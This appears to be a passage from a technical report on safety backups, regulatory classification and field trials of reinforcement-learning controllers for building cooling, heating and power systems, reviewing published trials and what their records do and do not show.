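The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which predate the amendment, say that whoever classifies a system should consider whether a separate backup could prevent the harm. They also say that the class covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, which would exclude most offices and private sites. The Commission's companion draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

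An independent backup may thus help to keep the *agent* out of the high-risk class, while a learned *trigger* could fall into it. The draft guidelines give AI that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function. A set of neural networks that determines when to take control of a power network from its agent looks similar. A thermostat with limits set by an engineer is probably not an AI system under the Act. The distinction is sometimes narrow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown, but not if an operator merely checks its results.

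According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems that follow the Act's official technical standards will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, so there was none yet for robustness or backups.

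In the meantime, AESIA's guide is more concrete. It makes the provider responsible for fail-safe mechanisms and a recovery plan, and says the operator should know both. If the people responsible don't answer an alert within a safe time, the system should shut down automatically. In a heating plant, that has to mean shutting down the agent and starting the backup, because shutting off the heat would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The guide's examples are a staff-promotion system and a detector of false police reports, and most of its advice on redundancy is about copies of data and servers.

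### Functional-safety standards

Engineers had rules for automatic protection long before the AI Act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4. For functions that have to act more than once a year, level 1, the lowest, allows a dangerous failure rate of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour. Unlike a law, the standard has no date of application, and it usually becomes binding when a regulation, customer or insurer requires it.

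The trigger in the base-rate example misses about 1.75 dangers a year, or one in 5,000 hours, which is twenty times the limit for level 1. The comparison is rough because the standard's rates refer to random hardware failures, while the standard addresses design errors through requirements on how engineers specify, build and check the system. But it shows roughly how far a 95% detection rate falls short of what industry normally expects of a protective device.

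Testing alone can hardly close that gap. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a plant would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. A more realistic design uses the learned trigger to reduce the number of dangerous situations and leaves the last line of defence to a relay or safety valve that engineers can analyse completely.

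## What have trials on real equipment shown?

Most learning agents for buildings have never been tested in a real one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 11% of building-control studies included a test in a real building. The trials mostly concern heating and cooling, and the agent usually works above a conventional controller that can take over.

### A water heater in a laboratory

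Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning applied to an electric water heater*, tested the thermostat-style shield from their earlier simulations on a real household heater in Belgium. The tank had eight temperature sensors, and an automatic valve drew about 120 litres of hot water a day to imitate a family. The agent knew the next day's electricity prices and switched the heating element on or off. The backup controller again enforced a lower and an upper limit on the tank's charge. (The paper gives these limits, 25% and 100%, only for its simulations.)

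The baseline was a thermostat that switched on at the lower limit and heated until the tank was full, regardless of price. Over 40 days, the agent's electricity cost 15% less. Excluding the first ten days, when the agent was still exploring, the saving was 28%.

These two figures also show what the exploration cost. Suppose the thermostat cost one unit a day:

agent, all 40 days: 0.85 × 40 = 34 units
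agent, last 30 days: 0.72 × 30 = 21.6 units
agent, first ten days: 34 − 21.6 = 12.4 units

The agent therefore cost about 24% more to run than the thermostat while it explored. The extra cost hardly matters for one water heater, whose electricity cost less than about €8 over the whole trial, but it could matter a good deal for a factory.

Ruelens and colleagues don't report how often the backup intervened, although the agent's records contained both the requested and the executed action. The backup must have intervened often on the first day, when the agent chose "on" and "off" with equal probability. A 2.36 kW element that is on half the time uses 28 kWh a day, whereas heating 120 litres takes about 6.6 kWh by the paper's estimate of household use. Once the tank was full, the backup must have refused roughly three quarters of the requests to heat.

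### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who applied them by hand. By 2018, a new version controlled the cooling directly in several data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient action that met its safety constraints.

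The system had eight safety mechanisms. Before an action reached the plant, the agent discarded options in which it had low confidence. A two-layer check then tested the chosen action, first in the cloud against the operators' list of constraints and then on site against the local control system's limits. During operation, the system monitored the plant for violations and maintained constant communication between the cloud and the equipment. After a violation, it switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Local rules and heuristics could take over whenever the agent was off, and operators could override it at any time.

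The on-site check is probably the most valuable of these for a designer to copy, because it still works if the cloud software has a fault and it leaves the operators in charge of the limits.

Energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and around 30% below it nine months later. These savings were measured against the plant's own past, so they would include the effect of any other improvements made during those months. Gamble and Gao do not report how many overrides or failovers occurred, so readers cannot tell which of the eight mechanisms were ever needed.

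Google's older and better-known figure is that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected that the figure was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

### Chiller plants in two commercial facilities

The later commercial trials are much better documented. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the data-centre method to two chiller plants, which supply cold water to cool buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems.

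Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and demand. The group left out the two hours after each handover, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the campus had the smaller saving. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the baseline was stronger than usual.

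The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements, such as water temperature. It could check the action limits exactly, but it had to predict the measurements. At each five-minute step it worked as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 candidate actions that meet the action limits.
2. Predict each one's energy use and its effect on the measurements with an ensemble of ten neural networks.
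3. Discard every action for which the predicted measurement plus one standard deviation of the ensemble exceeds a limit.
4. Choose the action with the lowest energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps, try a promising but uncertain action instead.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the networks predict 7.0 °C on average. The action passes if the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.1 °C, but fails if it is 0.3 °C. This margin of one standard deviation is much smaller than the 4.26 used in the Gaussian-process shield, and Luo and colleagues accepted that small violations of the limits would occur. The agent met most of the limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

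Control returned automatically to Trane's rules if the agent violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or had no permitted action left. Either company could also switch the agent off by hand. An operator then had to turn it back on, which prevented rapid switching but lost some savings.

Luo and colleagues report that control returned to the rule-based controller several times for reasons unrelated to danger, though they don't say how often it returned overall. At some steps, no action could satisfy all the constraints because they contradicted each other, and the engineers had to work out which ones the facility really needed. A count of overrides alone would have mixed these specification errors with real hazards, so a useful log also has to record the cause of each override.

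The old controller's data was poor for training. There was about ten times as much of it as the agent's own, but the rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load without using the actions. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing actions. The group fixed this partly by choosing the inputs by hand and partly by training only on data from days when the agent controlled the plant. They also tested each new network on a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses at low load, before letting it control the plant.

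In one case the agent compensated for a chiller thermometer that seemed to be faulty. The thermometer read about 1 °C higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so the agent set the chiller's temperature above the apparent limit, which kept the main pipe's reading exactly at the limit. This was correct if the main thermometer was accurate. If it was reading too low, the real temperature would have exceeded the limit and the log would not have shown it.

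Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts their commercial trials as reinforcement learning, but would count the data-centre system only if a public primary source showed that it wasn't predictive control. The difference is small in practice, because the commercial agent planned only 15 minutes ahead and searched through predicted outcomes much as a predictive controller would. A fixed rule set how many chillers to run, the one decision with longer effects.

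### Other data centres

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on logged data and used it to cool a working data centre. In 2,000 hours of experiments, the agent saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy without violating safety or operational limits. This result suggests that logged data can be enough to give an agent a useful start, despite the difficulties at the chiller plants.

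Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that supply-fan energy fell by an average of 20% and water use by an average of 4% in one pilot region. Meta has used AI to set the airflow in its data centres since 2021.

These percentages cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Meta's covers only fans, Luo and colleagues' covers a whole chiller plant, and Google's compares energy use per unit of cooling with past levels. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

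### A house in Indiana

Mulayim and colleagues ran a learning agent and a predictive controller for a month each in the same occupied, detached 1920s house in West Lafayette. The earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that they knew of totaled 43 days, 30 of them from a single study.

Both controllers chose a thermostat set-point every hour, and the heat pump's own controls then worked towards it. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6:00 and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The agent started from a clone of the old controller, without training in a simulator, and kept learning in the house. Three other safeguards protected the occupants: limits on heating power in the agent's optimiser, the thermostat's built-in limits, and a fixed rule that blocked any set-point below 17 °C. The predictive controller had the same 17 °C minimum.

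The baseline was the house's ordinary thermostat control. The "adjusted" saving in the table excludes any savings from keeping the house cooler.

| | Ordinary control | Predictive control | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4 to 31% | 3 to 38% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
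| Adjusted saving | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The agent appears to have saved more energy than the predictive controller, but the difference of 2.8 percentage points is far smaller than the uncertainty. More than half of the agent's saving came from keeping the house colder. The average temperature was 1.2 °C below the occupants' average preference of 19.5 °C, and predicted dissatisfaction was above the 10% that practitioners usually accept. After the adjustment, the predictive controller saved slightly more, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

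The occupants reported discomfort three times during the agent's month. One report came on the second day, after indoor temperatures had dropped. Cloning had left the agent with a weight of almost zero on temperature errors, so its optimisation initially gave very little priority to comfort. Mulayim and colleagues had the agent update every two hours on the first day, and the weight rose quickly. The other two reports came in mid-February, when the set-point and the measured temperature were both 18 °C.

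The 17 °C minimum could not have prevented those two complaints, because the house was warmer than that. During the day, it let the agent choose a set-point up to 3 °C below the temperature the occupants preferred. It protects against extreme cold, but keeping the occupants comfortable would have required a second minimum that followed their schedule. It also limits only the set-point, so the house could still fall below 17 °C if the heat pump broke down. The paper does not report how often the minimum changed one of the agent's commands.

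Failures outside the agent caused more trouble. Problems with the measurement system or the internet connection to outside services interrupted the agent five times, for about seven days in total, and each took between half a day and two days of work to fix. If such a failure keeps a command from reaching the thermostat but the log records it as executed, the agent can learn the wrong effect for that command, as it can when a shield's override is missing from its data. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the set-point back from the thermostat before using the data.

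### A valve controller in shadow mode

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that proposes positions for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel's rooms and supply air. Like the agent in the Indiana house, it is designed to update itself every night from the building's own data. It has not yet controlled any valves. Since 19 September 2026, an earlier version that does not update itself has run on 104 units in shadow mode, meaning its proposals are not applied, so there are no measured savings or comfort results.

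The fixed safety envelope has four parts, none of which the agent can change:

- **Rate limit.** A command may differ from the last executed valve position by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle.
- **Dwell guard.** The controller holds a position for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2%.
- **Promotion and demotion.** A unit can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it. It goes back automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.
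- **Write permission.** The system sends commands only to units that a separate register lists as live.

The rate limit and the dwell guard protect the valve and smooth the handover, but they don't keep the room cool. A faulty policy could close a fully open valve in ten permitted steps and leave it shut. Only the demotion rule would then respond, after the room had been too warm for some time. The envelope doesn't check whether the old controller could still cool the room in time, which is probably acceptable for a hotel bedroom but would not be for a server room.

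In a simulated comparison on one unit, the hotel's historical control had a comfort-violation rate of 57.4%, so the definition of a violation must be strict, and the 60% threshold is less loose than it looks. The agent's rate was 42.3%, slightly too high for automatic promotion.

#### Learning without a simulator

The frozen version trained in a simulator built from hotel records, which caused a problem that also affects other agents trained on logs. The old controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the data. A simulator that copies this pattern can show a room warming because the valve opened. In one test, energy use fell as the valve opened in 26 of 45 simulated units, although the two rose together in the raw data.

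The newer version does not use a simulator. Each night it performs up to 10,000 learning updates on recorded transitions, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen policy. The system scores the resulting policy on data from Sundays held out of training, and an approved policy replaces the old one without a restart. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of data through a version without the extra safeguards on learning, its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the old controller's.

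Evidence from trials is harder to accumulate when an agent retrains every night, because a different policy may be running the morning after a test. The safety case therefore has to be based on the parts that stay fixed, which is a good reason to strengthen the safety envelope before the agent controls real equipment.

#### What the shadow run found

A complete decision for 95 units took less than 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for a five-minute cycle. The proposals generally rose with room temperature, as they should, but on fan-coil units, which the policy had never trained on, they jumped between the extremes. The group could not calculate energy use because the energy meter was awaiting repair.

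Ali and colleagues report that the rate limit "barely engages". This is the closest any of these sources comes to a record of overrides, but it may not hold in live operation. In shadow mode, the limit is measured from the position the old controller chose, whereas once the agent is in charge, it is measured from the agent's own previous command.

The next step is a pilot in which the agent and the old controller alternate by day. To measure savings, the group has built a regression that uses the weather to estimate how much energy the old controller would have used. At a second hotel, its estimate for 46 held-out days was within 0.07% of the actual total. For a different period of 43 days, it was off by 7.85% because the hotel's energy use had changed. An error of that size could hide a real saving of 5% or show one that didn't exist.

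### Batteries, microgrids and power networks

Trials of learning agents on electrical networks appear to be further behind. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a voltage controller in simulation and tested it on tens of thousands of scenarios, all on a standard 14-node model network. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* used a simulated 21 kWh battery, whose model included temperature and ageing. Damare and colleagues tested their inverter shield on an industrial real-time simulator, which is closer to hardware but still can't damage anything.

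Su and colleagues list a gas-turbine controller among the real deployments in power systems. Siemens Energy and DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, developed it together in 2019. It is used in power generation, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave when controlling voltages or switching lines.

The slower progress is understandable. A building that receives a bad cooling command warms up over minutes or hours, which gives an operator time to step in. Damare and colleagues' inverter could exceed its voltage limit in about 9 milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene, so the automatic backup would have to work the first time. A battery that trades on hourly prices would be easier to start with, because its charge changes slowly and its own electronics can enforce the charge limits.

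### What a short trial can establish

A trial of a few months can measure a large saving reasonably well. Ali and colleagues used the daily errors of their regression to calculate that, at 68% confidence, their pilot would need about four weeks to measure a true saving of 10% to within 5 percentage points, and about four months to measure a saving of 5% to within 2.5 points. Because the required time grows with the square of the precision, 95% confidence takes almost four times as long. That means three to four months for the larger saving and more than a year for the smaller one. With 23 usable days for each advanced controller, the house trial had little chance of distinguishing two controllers whose savings differed by 3 points.

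The choice of days can also make an agent's performance look better than it was. Mulayim and colleagues left out days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of control, which removed about nine of the agent's 32 days. That is sensible for comparing algorithms, but an owner also pays for energy on the bad days. An alternating trial would have a similar problem if the analysis dropped the hours after every emergency handover, because the agent may have done worst in those hours. To measure what the complete system saves, the tester should attribute every hour of an agent's day to the agent, including the hours when the backup was running.

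Trials are especially useful for showing the practical set-up work that simulations leave out. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their agent in another house would take six working days, and the predictive controller nine. Even one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000 in the United States, as much as a typical home would save in several years. By that estimate, neither controller is worth installing in a single house until the set-up is nearly automatic. Larger buildings can justify more work, but the chiller trials also needed months of discussion about constraints and sensors.

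*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition meant to reduce this work. Entrants must design a single controller that can run buildings it has never seen. They compete in simulation until January 2027, after which the organisers, who include Google researchers, plan live trials at four partner sites. Entrants will not control the physical equipment directly.

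Short trials are unlikely to reveal rare failures. In a three-month trial where an agent controls a plant on alternate days, it is in control for about 45 days. If some combination of weather and broken equipment causes a serious failure once in ten years on average, the chance of it occurring during those 45 days is about 1.2%. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours (83 days) without a violation is among the best results available, but it is still statistically compatible with violations on up to 13 days a year.

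A trial's season matters as well as its length. The chiller trials ran mainly in the months between the hottest and coolest parts of the year, and the agent saved least in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment had little capacity to spare. A wrong action would also do the most harm in these conditions. No family depended on the water heater, and the Indiana trial lasted for part of one winter.

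Better records would make short trials far more informative. The papers on the water heater, Google's data centres, the chiller plants and the house describe a backup, but none reports how often it acted. If a year's log contains 38 takeovers that a later simulation confirms were necessary, and separate tests show that the trigger catches 95% of dangerous situations, then there were probably about 40 such situations and the trigger missed two. An engineer could make that estimate without waiting for an accident if, for each takeover, the log recorded the state of the plant, the agent's proposed action and the cause.
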